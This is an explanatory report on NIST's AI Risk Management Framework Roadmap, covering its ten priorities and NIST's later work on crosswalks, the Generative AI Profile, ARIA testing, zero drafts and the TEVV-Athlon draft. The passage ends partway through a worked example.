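# The NIST AI RMF Roadmap: its ten priorities and what NIST has delivered

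## January 2023: the framework and the ten priorities published with it

On January 26, 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a set of guidelines for managing the risks of AI. With it, NIST published the Roadmap for the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework, a short web document that lists ten areas of further work on the guidelines. NIST is an agency of the Commerce Department and does not regulate. It works on measurement science and standards, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*. Following the AI RMF is voluntary unless a law, a customer or a contract requires it.

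Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The relevant section, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years from January 1, 2021 to work on a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI, and required periodic updates. NIST published the framework 25 days after the two years ended. Congress also required it to include case studies of organizations using it and to align with international standards "as appropriate". AI RMF 1.0 has no case studies. The Roadmap lists them as priority 6, so at least one of the ten priorities is something Congress required and NIST put off. It is less clear whether the same is true of priority 1, alignment with international standards, because NIST had already borrowed many of its definitions from such standards.

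NIST announced the framework after 18 months of work with companies, researchers and civil society, and released with it a draft Playbook of suggested actions, the Roadmap, and the first two crosswalks. A crosswalk is a table that matches items of the AI RMF to the clauses of another standard or framework, so that a company already following one can see how much of the other it has covered. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said that the framework should apply to any sector and any AI technology, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that day. That broad scope explains much of what NIST left for later, because guidance that has to fit a bank, a hospital and a chatbot company can't be very specific about any of them.

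### What AI RMF 1.0 contains

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) centers on 72 outcomes, grouped under four core functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers the setting in which a system will operate and whom it could affect. Measure covers testing the system and tracking its risks. Manage covers deciding what to do about those risks, which can include not deploying the system. The outcomes describe what should be in place without prescribing how to achieve it. Under GOVERN 1.6, for example, an organization should have a way to keep an inventory of its AI systems, but it can choose the method.

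NIST wants these outcomes to serve seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The first, which NIST treats as a precondition for the rest, is validity and reliability, meaning that a system does its intended job correctly and keeps doing so. The other six are safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

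The Roadmap often uses the term TEVV, which stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, the work of checking that a system does what it should in the setting where people use it. In Appendix A of the framework, NIST spreads this work over a system's whole life. Staff check the assumptions behind a design, then the model, then its integration into production. After release, they monitor the system and track incidents. Ideally, the people who verify and validate a system are not the people who test and evaluate it.

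A profile is a version of the AI RMF adapted to one sector, technology or use. NIST took the idea from its older Cybersecurity Framework. Pascoe (2022), in *Exactly What Is An AI RMF Profile?*, slides for a NIST workshop three months before the launch, cited cybersecurity profiles for the smart grid, for positioning and timing services such as those provided by satellite, and for the financial sector. The slides described two types of AI RMF profile. Use-case profiles cover a particular application, and temporal profiles describe either how an organization manages AI risk now or how it wants to. Comparing the current and target profiles reveals the gaps. By January NIST had added cross-sectoral profiles, for technologies such as large language models that are used across many sectors.

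### The ten priorities

The table lists the ten priorities in the Roadmap's order, with the part NIST took on and the passage of the framework each priority addresses. NIST uses "socio-technical" to describe looking at a system together with the people and institutions around it.

| Priority | What NIST wrote about its own part | The gap NIST left in AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alignment with international standards, and crosswalks | Tracks standards work, advises agencies on where to engage, takes part in selected efforts | Many definitions come from international standards, but there is no clause-by-clause mapping; the executive summary treats alignment as continuing work |
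| 2. Expanded TEVV | Will work with others on tools, benchmarks, testbeds and standardized methods, including socio-technical ones | Section 1.2.1: no consensus on robust, verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness |
| 3. Profiles | Encourages organizations and individuals to write them | Section 6: defines profiles, but includes none and prescribes no template |
| 4. Guidance on trade-offs among characteristics | Intends to investigate key concepts and develop guidance | Section 3: analysis can expose a trade-off but not settle it |
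| 5. Measuring the framework's effectiveness | Will work with evaluation experts and users on methods to capture and share lessons | Section 4: leaves evaluation to future NIST activities |
| 6. Case studies | Names no task for itself | No case studies, though Congress required them |
| 7. Guidance on human factors and human-AI teaming | Intends to investigate which team arrangements reduce harm | Appendix C: lists open questions about oversight, bias and how people read AI output |
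| 8. Guidance on explainability and interpretability | Has identified a need to connect the field to risk management | Section 3.5 and MEASURE 2.9: organizations should explain their models, with no test of how much explanation is enough |
| 9. Guidance on methods for setting risk tolerances | Will work with the community to identify approaches | Section 1.2.2: organizations set their own tolerance, with no method for doing so |
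| 10. Tutorials and other resources | Will encourage experts to write teaching material, and lend technical expertise | GOVERN 2.2 and MAP 1.2: expect trained staff and interdisciplinary teams, with no teaching material |

The measurement gap behind priority 2 is probably the most serious. Measure has 22 of the 72 outcomes, more than any other function, so the framework depends most on the area where NIST thought the methods were weakest. Section 1.2.1 gives the reasons. The company that builds a model and the company that deploys it may use different metrics, and the builder may not disclose its own. Laboratory results may not hold up in ordinary use. People can game a metric or oversimplify it. If software is meant to replace human work, evaluators also need a baseline for how well people did that work, which is hard to establish when the software does the task differently.

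This problem also affects other priorities. In section 4, NIST planned to evaluate the AI RMF partly by bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems. That requires an accepted way to measure trustworthiness, so progress on priority 5 depends largely on progress on priority 2.

Trade-offs are a different kind of gap because better measurement would only partly close it. In NIST's example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, and the lost accuracy can then affect decisions about fairness. A team could measure each of these effects and still not know what to do. NIST acknowledges in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the web edition of section 3, that such analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The answer depends on the values involved, and NIST asks only that organizations reach it openly and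 be able to justify it. For guidance under priority 4, a procedure therefore seems more realistic than a formula. It would cover who decides, whom they consult and what they write down.

The open questions behind priority 7 are more empirical. In Appendix C, NIST observed that a person and an AI system working together sometimes do better than either alone, but that in some perceptual tasks the system amplifies the person's biases and the pair decides worse than either would alone. NIST wanted research on whether staff have the power and incentive to challenge a system's output, and suggested collecting data on how often they overrule it and why.

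Priority 8 starts from NIST's distinction between transparency (what happened in a system), explainability (how the system reached a decision) and interpretability (why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user). The framework also recommends fitting the explanation to the listener's role and skill. A loan applicant and an auditor, for example, need different explanations of the same refusal, but AI RMF 1.0 has no procedure for deciding what each should get.

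NIST acknowledged that profiles (priority 3) and case studies (priority 6) can be similar. A profile adapts the framework to a setting, while a case study reports what happened when somebody used it, including the problems, the cost and the time. Work on priority 5 would also require this sort of evidence.

### Risk tolerance, worked through

Priority 9, which calls for guidance on risk tolerance, is the clearest example of how missing guidance affects the rest of the framework. Several of the 72 outcomes depend on risk tolerance, which NIST defines as an organization's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives.

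An imaginary hospital wants software to sort incoming patients by urgency. Under GOVERN 1.3, its managers decide how much risk management the project needs, based on the hospital's risk tolerance. Under MAP 1.5, they determine and document that tolerance. Under MEASURE 2.6, they show that the risk remaining after all precautions does not exceed it. If the software misses 2 of every 1,000 urgent cases in a trial, it passes this test at a hospital with a documented tolerance of 3 per 1,000 but fails at one with a tolerance of 1 per 1,000. Both hospitals have done what the framework recommends, but neither can learn from it which figure was sensible, or whether to count missed cases rather than deaths per year or the gap between the software and an experienced nurse.

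NIST deliberately left the acceptable level of risk open, writing in section 1.2.2 (1.1.2 in the web edition, *Framing Risk*, 2023) that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". According to NIST, organizations should follow their sector's rules where those exist and otherwise define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. Although the framework is meant for every sector, NIST concedes that while tolerances remain difficult to specify, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts. NIST does set one limit, though most decisions about AI fall well short of it. In section 1.2.3, it recommends safely stopping development and deployment when severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present.

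An agency without regulatory powers has good reasons not to set the number. Acceptable risk varies with the use, the law and the people affected, and it changes over time. But NIST could still describe methods for choosing the number, such as how to start from the error rate of current practice or how to bring affected people into the decision, and leave the figure itself to the hospital. Priority 9 calls for guidance of this kind, and its heading repeats the word "reasonable" from section 1.2.2.

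### What the wording commits NIST to

The roadmap commits NIST to very little. It introduces the ten priorities as activities that "could be carried out" by NIST with other organizations, or by those organizations alone. How much NIST does depends in part on its resources. No priority has a date, a responsible office or a measure of success. Inside Cybersecurity's *NIST's 'roadmap' for AI risk management framework foresees extensive industry engagement* described the list as ten potential areas for collaboration with industry.

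NIST was more definite in the framework itself, where it expected a formal review with outside input no later than 2028 and promised to review comments on the Playbook twice a year. The caveat about resources had a real basis. Congress authorized $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, but NIST can spend that money only if Congress separately appropriates it.

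NIST committed to more under some priorities than others. It wrote that it "will" do something under TEVV, effectiveness, risk tolerances and tutorials, but only that it "intends to investigate" under trade-offs and human-AI teaming. For explainability, it noted a need. For standards, it described work already under way but did not promise any particular crosswalk. It assigned itself no work on profiles or case studies.

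What NIST promised to produce matters at least as much as these verbs when ranking the priorities, and considering it partly reverses the order. Where NIST wrote "will", it mostly committed to collaborate or, for tutorials, to encourage others. Four headings begin with "Guidance" (priorities 4, 7, 8 and 9), but NIST wrote that it would develop guidance only under priority 4, one of the two with the softer verb. Under priority 9, where it used "will", it committed to identifying approaches, and a workshop might be enough to meet that commitment.

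The Roadmap does not define when a priority is complete, so the most usable way to judge progress is by the stage NIST's documents have reached. NIST may begin with a concept note outlining a planned document, then issue an initial public draft for comment before the final publication. Only a final publication counts as delivered guidance. An organization that bases its procedures on a draft risks having to redo them if the final version differs.

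### The text since 2023

NIST wrote in the Roadmap that its activities would change as AI technologies and experience evolved. It mentioned future versions of the document under priority 5 and invited comments at any time. A copy of NIST's page printed on August 1, 2024 gives March 14, 2023 as the date of the last update. In July 2026, the Roadmap on the AI Resource Center (AIRC), the website NIST opened in March 2023 for the framework and related material, still had the same ten priorities, word for word. NIST had made only cosmetic changes: it had removed a graphic, changed the sentence that pointed to it, given the invitation to comment a heading, and added a banner saying that it is updating AI RMF 1.0.

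In July 2026, Priority 1 still had outdated labels for two of the standards that NIST meant to align with. It lists these standards, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), as "DIS 42001" and "NP 42005". DIS means draft international standard, and NP means new proposal, a much earlier stage. The finished 42001, on management systems for AI, is ISO/IEC (2023), published on December 18, 2023. The finished 42005 is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), published on May 28, 2025.

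NIST has not withdrawn the Roadmap. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed it among the framework's companions. Its future is less clear than the Playbook's. The Playbook's pages, including NIST's *Measure*, carry a notice that NIST will update the Playbook after revising the framework. The Roadmap's page carries only the banner about the framework and does not indicate whether NIST will publish a new list of priorities.

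## 2023 and 2024: crosswalks, the generative AI profile and the first evaluation program

NIST barely edited the Roadmap after January 2023, but work on its first three priorities (international standards, testing and profiles) soon began. Work on standards started first, when NIST released two crosswalks on the same day as the framework.

### Crosswalks

One of the two crosswalks matched the framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard with guidance on managing AI risk. In the other, NIST compared the framework's seven trustworthiness characteristics with the terms in four policy documents: the OECD's Recommendation on AI, the EU's proposed AI Act, the US Executive Order 13960 and the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. By June 2026, NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page on the AIRC had twelve entries.

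| Date | Compared with the AI RMF | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| January 26, 2023 | ISO/IEC 23894, final draft (since superseded) | NIST |
| January 26, 2023 | OECD, EU and US policy documents | NIST |
| April 12, 2023 | Framework to Build Trust in AI | BSA, a software trade association |
| October 10, 2023 | AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework | NIST |
| December 7, 2023 | A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for AI | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, UC Berkeley |
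| No date | ISO/IEC 42001 (management systems), final draft | Microsoft |
| April 11, 2024 | ISO/IEC 5338 (AI life cycle) and 5339 (AI applications) | INCITS, a US standards committee |
| April 29 and September 17, 2024 | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business: terms, then concepts | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| December 23, 2024 | Korea's Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI | TTA, a Korean standards body |
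| May 28, 2025 | AI Verify again, this time with NIST's generative AI profile | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority |
| August 14, 2025 | ISO/IEC 42005 (impact assessment) | INCITS/AI |
| August 14, 2025 | ISO/IEC 23894, revised | INCITS/AI |

Outside bodies wrote most of these crosswalks. NIST provided only three, the most recent in October 2023, though its name also appears in the titles of the two Japanese documents. According to NIST's standards page, the Roadmap gave six ISO/IEC standards as examples for crosswalks. Three of the six (5338, 42001 and 42005) now have crosswalks, none of them written by NIST. The other three are 38507 (governance of AI in organizations), 22989 (concepts and terminology) and 24028 (trustworthiness). The lack of a crosswalk to 22989 probably matters least because, according to the 5338 crosswalk on NIST's site, the framework already shares some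 of its foundations with that standard.

The crosswalks also differ a lot in detail. INCITS/AI's revised crosswalk for 23894 gives each of the four core functions a single list of clauses. NIST's crosswalk for Singapore (2023) has a list for each category within a function, so all seven outcomes under "Govern 1" share one list. Microsoft mapped each outcome separately, which makes its crosswalk the most useful for seeing what a match means.

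Under GOVERN 1.1, an organization should understand, manage and document the legal requirements that apply to its AI. In the 42001 crosswalk on NIST's site, Microsoft matched this outcome to four passages:

- clause 4.1, on understanding the organization and its context
- clause 6.2, on AI objectives and planning to achieve them
- B.2.2, on the AI policy
- B.2.4, on reviewing that policy

A company that already follows 42001 therefore knows where to look for evidence that it meets GOVERN 1.1. But none of the four headings refers to the law. The company could review its AI policy every year and still have no list of the laws that apply to its chatbot. The match is also unreliable in the other direction, because Clause 4.1 appears beside MAP 1.3, MAP 1.4 and MAP 4.1 as well. A company with a complete list of legal requirements has therefore covered only part of what Microsoft associates with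 that clause.

Some matches are even weaker. For MAP 1.5, which covers setting a risk tolerance, Microsoft lists only clause 6.1.1, which it labels "Objective" in that row but "General" in others. Microsoft worked from the final draft of the standard, so anyone relying on the table would need to check it against the finished version. INCITS/AI's 42005 crosswalk also refers to a draft in its column heading, although ISO/IEC had published the finished standard three months before the crosswalk's date.

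A match in a crosswalk therefore shows that the two documents have related content. NIST warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't imply that either document comprehensively covers the other. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework and The U.S* went further, describing the Singapore crosswalk as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the other's criteria. Helping to meet those criteria isn't the same as meeting them all, so an auditor would still need to check each requirement separately.

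### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. The Roadmap had let NIST decide how much to do, but the order gave it deadlines and a legal mandate, which lasted until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The change was largest for profiles. The Roadmap had only encouraged others to write them, but section 4.1(a)(i)(A) of the order required NIST itself to produce a companion to the framework for generative AI.

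NIST released four drafts on April 29, 2024, just after the order's 180-day mark, according to *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions*. They covered generative AI risks, secure software development, transparency about AI-made content, and global standards. On July 26, the 270th day, NIST published final versions of all but the content transparency draft. It also released two new products that day, according to *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. One was Dioptra, free software for measuring how much an attack degrades a model's performance. The other was a first draft of guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models, from the US AI Safety Institute, a new center within NIST.

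NIST issued three final publications in nine months, which was quick given that the framework itself had taken 18 months, but all of this work fell under security or the first three priorities. None of the July releases gave guidance on trade-offs, risk tolerance, explainability or human-AI teaming. With limited resources, NIST had an obvious reason to do the work with deadlines first.

*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5) belongs to priority 1. NIST set out how US organizations could work with others abroad to develop and adopt AI standards, and suggested involving a wider range of disciplines and countries. Its recommendations include sharing tools that help people implement standards and favoring standards that apply across sectors, according to Tech Policy Press' *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*. The same article quotes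 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who found it helpful that NIST sorted topics roughly by readiness, since a standard needs an established practice to standardize. The plan covers participation in standards work and doesn't align any clause of the framework with other documents.

### The Generative AI Profile

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) is a cross-sectoral profile. NIST drew on public comments and an open working group that met online. The group concentrated on four topics, which shaped the profile: governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance, which means tracking where a piece of content came from and who has changed it.

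NIST first describes twelve risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What NIST includes |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | Confident but false output, often called "hallucination" |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, advice on self-harm or crime |
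| Data privacy | Leaking, inferring or misusing personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources for training and running models |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups, overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, unjustified aversion, emotional entanglement |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation at scale |
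| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on the models themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying protected works, exposing trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material, intimate images without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or badly vetted data, models and software from suppliers |

NIST limited the list to risks for which evidence already existed and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. As a result, parts of the text are now dated. For instance, NIST relied on studies of biological weapons risk in which the language models of the time gave attackers little more help than a search engine did.

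The rest of the profile consists mostly of suggested actions, each attached to one of the framework's outcomes and tagged with the risks it addresses. One of these risks is confabulation. NIST explains that a language model predicts the next word from statistical patterns in its training data, so it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. A false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, and a model may add invented citations that make the error more convincing. One action tagged with confabulation is MS-2.5-003, the third action under MEASURE 2.5, the outcome that a system is shown to be valid and reliable. The action is to review and verify the sources and citations in a system's output before deployment and during monitoring.

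A hospital could act on this right away by having its doctors open every reference in a sample of summaries, but NIST leaves the hospital to decide how large the sample should be and how many false citations are too many. Another action with the same tag, GV-1.3-002, is to set minimum performance thresholds before approving deployment. Those thresholds depend on risk tolerance, for which the guidance is still missing.

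The profile has 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. They cover 49 of the framework's 72 outcomes. MAP 1.5, on setting risk tolerances, is among the 23 with no actions. NIST says it concentrated on the working group's topics and may add the other outcomes later. This focus also skews the coverage of risks. About a third of the actions are tagged for information integrity, many of them because they concern content provenance, while 18 are tagged for confabulation and only four for environmental impacts. The number of actions therefore isn't a reliable sign of how serious NIST considers a risk.

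The profile is easiest to criticize for its length. The April draft was even longer, with more than 400 actions, according to *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. NIST roughly halved the number in three months, and it stresses in the final version that not every action applies to every organization. This only partly addresses the complaint, because NIST doesn't rank the actions and lists the relevant kinds of staff by outcome instead of by action. A small company therefore has to read all the tables to find the parts meant for it. The count also understates the work, because one action can include several tasks. MS-2.11-002, on fairness, includes field tests, red-teaming, general fairness metrics and custom metrics developed with affected communities.

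*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) counts the profile among the best-known lists of AI risks and reports a related objection, that such lists are too general to use in most tests without adapting them to local norms and values. In October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and a US government partner tried out the profile at a security conference. Two teams of testers attacked office software from four providers, using six risk categories, and then assessed how useful the categories had been. The paper describes the design of the exercise but does not judge the profile, so it provides no clear test of the objection.

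### Profiles from outside NIST

The State Department took up the Roadmap's invitation to write profiles. By August 2024, it had released a *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which NIST described on its framework page as a practical guide for governments, companies and civil society. The profile covers designing, developing, deploying, using and governing AI in ways that respect international human rights. It departs somewhat from NIST's idea of a profile, because it starts from legal and moral commitments that apply to every sector, technology and use.

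### ARIA: testing with people

In the Generative AI Profile, NIST warned that a model's success on a professional licensing exam doesn't guarantee that it is valid or reliable in that profession. NIST had already launched a program in May 2024 to work on this problem, called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). ARIA is the clearest early work on priority 2, expanded testing.

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. In model testing, evaluators check claimed capabilities with prepared prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the system break its rules. In field testing, people use the system as they normally would. Running the same task through all three should reveal problems that any one of them would miss.

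The pilot used harmless tasks to represent risks from the Generative AI Profile, NIST said in an interview with AFCEA, an association for defense and government technology. Five organizations submitted seven AI applications, according to the pilot report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). In "TV Spoilers", an application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. "Meal Planner" tested whether an application respected dietary needs and other preferences, which stood in for risks of personalization such as bias. "Pathfinder", a travel task, tested for confident falsehoods. One suggested attack was to try to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

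The number of participants varied widely by testing level. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled in an online red-teaming round in September and October 2024, which was open to any adult living in the US. In its overview of the program, NIST had expected field testing to involve a large number of human interactions. The three example scores it later published are based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 sessions, according to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a NIST staff paper on the scoring method. Model testing used only 16 prompts across the three tasks.

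Seven annotators judged 508 dialogues across the whole pilot. They looked for guardrail violations, in which an application either released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. In the judgments that NIST (2025) labels calibrated, they found violations in 49 of 267 cases, or 18 percent. In the uncalibrated judgments, they found 185 violations, 445 cases without one, and 111 cases they couldn't decide, which shows that a violation can be hard to recognize even with a written definition. These figures don't measure how often the applications fail in ordinary use, because red teamers were trying to cause violations and some dialogues received more than one judgment.

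#### How the scores work

NIST combined the results in the Contextual Robustness Index. The index converts every judgment and questionnaire answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk, and then summarizes them step by step. For the meal planner, the annotators' assessments of five aspects of the model tests produced scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, with a mean of 6.30. For red teaming, NIST averaged the annotators' score (3.74) and the testers' own (3.05), which gives 3.39 after rounding. The same method gave 2.80 for field testing. The overall score is the highest of the three results, 6.30.

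| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: TV without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Taking the maximum is cautious because good results on one level can't offset bad ones on another, but it also makes the overall score sensitive to an unreliable result on any single level. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from the level with eight scripted prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores there arise from small samples. A simple average would have given it 4.16. The field testers were fairly content, with a risk score of 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the difference: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the model performs poorly on single scripted prompts, or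 the prompts don't resemble what real users ask.

The TV task has a similar gap. When field testers rated whether the application had revealed spoilers, their summary score was 0.0, the lowest possible risk. Annotators reading field-test dialogues put guardrail violations at 3.26. Perhaps people who haven't seen a series can't recognize a spoiler. Different definitions may also explain part of the gap, because annotators counted withheld information as a violation, while testers were asked only about spoilers. Either way, the gap is useful evidence for priority 2, because a company that relied on user surveys alone would have concluded that its guardrail worked.

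These results don't support a ranking of the three models, because each did a different task and NIST had not yet worked out how to express the uncertainty in the scores. According to JD Supra's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, the index was supposed to have ten dimensions, including all seven trustworthiness characteristics. The pilot's example scores cover only validity and reliability. NIST demonstrated that it can collect evidence from three kinds of testing and combine it into a score that a reader can trace back to individual questions, but it has yet to show that a high score predicts harm outside the test.

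The pilot report appeared in November 2025, about a year after the testing. The next step is the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, for others who want to run such evaluations. NIST's list of publications dates the manual September 18, 2026, but the entry was already there in June, so this may have been the planned release date.

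## 2025 and 2026: an order to revise the framework, and new drafts on testing and profiles

NIST's instructions from the White House changed while it was still working through the ARIA results. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the mandate behind NIST's 2024 guidance. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In America's AI Action Plan, released on July 23, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", as NIST (2026) quoted it in slides for its advisory committee.

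### The instruction and the state of the revision

The White House put this item in the plan's section on free speech and American values, arguing that government policy should not interfere with free expression and that the AI systems the government buys should be truthful and free of social agendas. On this view, even a voluntary federal framework could push companies to suppress lawful speech if it treats misinformation as a risk.

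The instruction fits badly with how NIST had planned to revise the framework. In the executive summary of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), and again in the Roadmap, NIST expected updates to follow from new technology, new standards and users' experience. The Action Plan named topics to remove but gave no evidence that the passages on them had caused problems for users. Removing them would not remove the risks either. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applicants must obey anti-discrimination laws regardless of NIST's wording.

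How much of the framework would change depends on what NIST counts as a reference. The executive summary contains none of the three terms, though it mentions inequitable outcomes and harm to the environment. Under GOVERN 3, however, organizations should prioritize workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST could hardly delete that whole category, because one of its two outcomes, GOVERN 3.2, covers who is responsible for overseeing an AI system. The instruction does not mention the Generative AI Profile, where misinformation is much more prominent.

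On a narrow reading of the order, NIST could comply by editing a few phrases. A broad reading might also cover MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact, or even fairness, one of the seven trustworthiness characteristics. If NIST removed or renumbered outcomes, other organizations would have work to do too, because the tables in the crosswalks and the Generative AI Profile refer to outcomes by number and would have to be redone.

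In the slides, dated March 27, 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work. In August its website carried a notice that a revised version was in progress. NIST does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the instruction, so version 1.0 remains the current text.

The Action Plan also affected the Roadmap's condition about resources. It has more than 90 recommended actions, and NIST counted over 25 that name the agency. Some of these overlap with the Roadmap, such as developing the science of AI evaluation. Others are new, including security standards for AI data centers, a benchmark for detecting deepfakes in court evidence, and tests of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The authorization for NIST's AI spending expired at the end of fiscal year 2025. Congress can still fund the work, but the larger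 agenda has no such multi-year funding target. NIST ended the slides by asking its advisers how to recruit AI researchers faster, which suggests it was also short of staff.

### Zero drafts: writing the first version of a standard

In March 2025, between the revocation and the Action Plan, NIST started AI Standards Zero Drafts, a project that belongs to priority 1. A zero draft is a text that NIST writes with public input and hands to a standards body as a starting point. NIST had heard complaints that AI standards take too long and that too few kinds of people help to write them. Adding people to a committee usually slows it down, so NIST wants to collect the wider range of views before the committee begins.

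The process has five steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which ones to prioritize and how to define them.
2. For each topic it selects, NIST publishes a concept paper or outline.
3. After comments, it writes an initial public draft.
4. It revises the draft in further rounds.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal.

The draft on the first topic, TEVV, goes next to INCITS/AI, the US committee that wrote several of the crosswalks. From there it could go to SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee for AI. NIST has no special influence over the text after submitting it, so even a completed zero draft could become a rather different standard or never become one.

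NIST offered four topics and took up two. The second is public documentation of datasets and models. NIST set aside the other two, terminology for the parts of AI systems and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, but may return to them if the project continues.

NIST released its TEVV outline on July 29, 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). The documentation outline was still "coming soon" at that point, according to a NIST bulletin (2025). A year later, documentation had moved ahead. In July 2026 NIST issued an initial public draft on documentation, took comments until September 16, and noted that the next revision might be the last. The draft lists the fields that a public document about a model or dataset should or could contain, and MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards*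 (2026) describes its templates as a way to make such documents comparable. TEVV was still at the outline stage at the end of that month. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reported that NIST's AI consortium had given TEVV its own task group on May 29. Documentation is probably the easier subject, because people can agree on what a developer should disclose about its tests without agreeing on how to run them.

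#### What industry asked for

In the TEVV outline, an organization starts from its objectives, derives requirements from them, and then chooses methods that can show whether a system meets those requirements. NIST acknowledged that some properties are testable in theory but not in practice. For large models, it is often not feasible to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification (formal verification), and tests usually yield probabilities instead of definite answers.

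In its comment of September 12, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a nonprofit supported by developers of advanced AI, asked for a separate appendix on general-purpose models, arguing that nobody can list in advance everything such a model might do. By contrast, it said, software that looks for pneumonia in X-rays has a narrow range of inputs and outputs and well-understood risks. The Forum also asked NIST to separate the testing of models from the testing of finished systems, since a company that builds a product on a model usually adds safeguards. It also wanted guidance on marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what people can already do with other tools. For example, a chatbot that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if the same instructions are in every library.

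TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, commented on the same day and asked for more detail almost everywhere. It wanted NIST to move adversarial testing, such as red teaming, from an appendix to the main text. It also asked for:

- a section on AI agents, which can act on their own
- monitoring that continues after release
- checks on the data and software that go into a model
- a library of standard metrics
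- a scheme for rating the severity of flaws, modeled on the one used for software vulnerabilities

These requests partly conflict with TechNet's praise for NIST's decision not to prescribe methods. TechNet answered that organizations could choose whatever suited them from the library. But someone still has to decide what the library includes, and NIST said in its July 2026 description of the project that the TEVV draft will not focus on specific methods. The Forum's appendix would be easier to accommodate because it could be added to a general text without changing it.

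### The TEVV-Athlon Framework

NIST went further on testing in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), an initial public draft open for comment from August 7 to October 6, 2026. NIST presents it as a response to the AI RMF's call for a TEVV methodology, which makes it the most direct work on priority 2 since ARIA. It is meant for any kind of AI, from statistical models to agents.

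The name TEVV-Athlon seems to be a play on "decathlon", since an organization tests a system in several ways and considers the results together. NIST calls the means of testing Events and Tools. They produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* (2026), a notice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), describes Blocks as "targeted measurement domains". An Event can be understood as an occasion for testing, such as a trial with users, and a Tool as an instrument for collecting data, such as a questionnaire.

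The organization builds and runs the assessment in the four stages listed in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026). The table applies them to an imaginary town whose chatbot tells residents which trash bin to put out and when. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | What the town does |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | Sets its objective: residents put out the right bin on the right day, and fewer of them call the office. |
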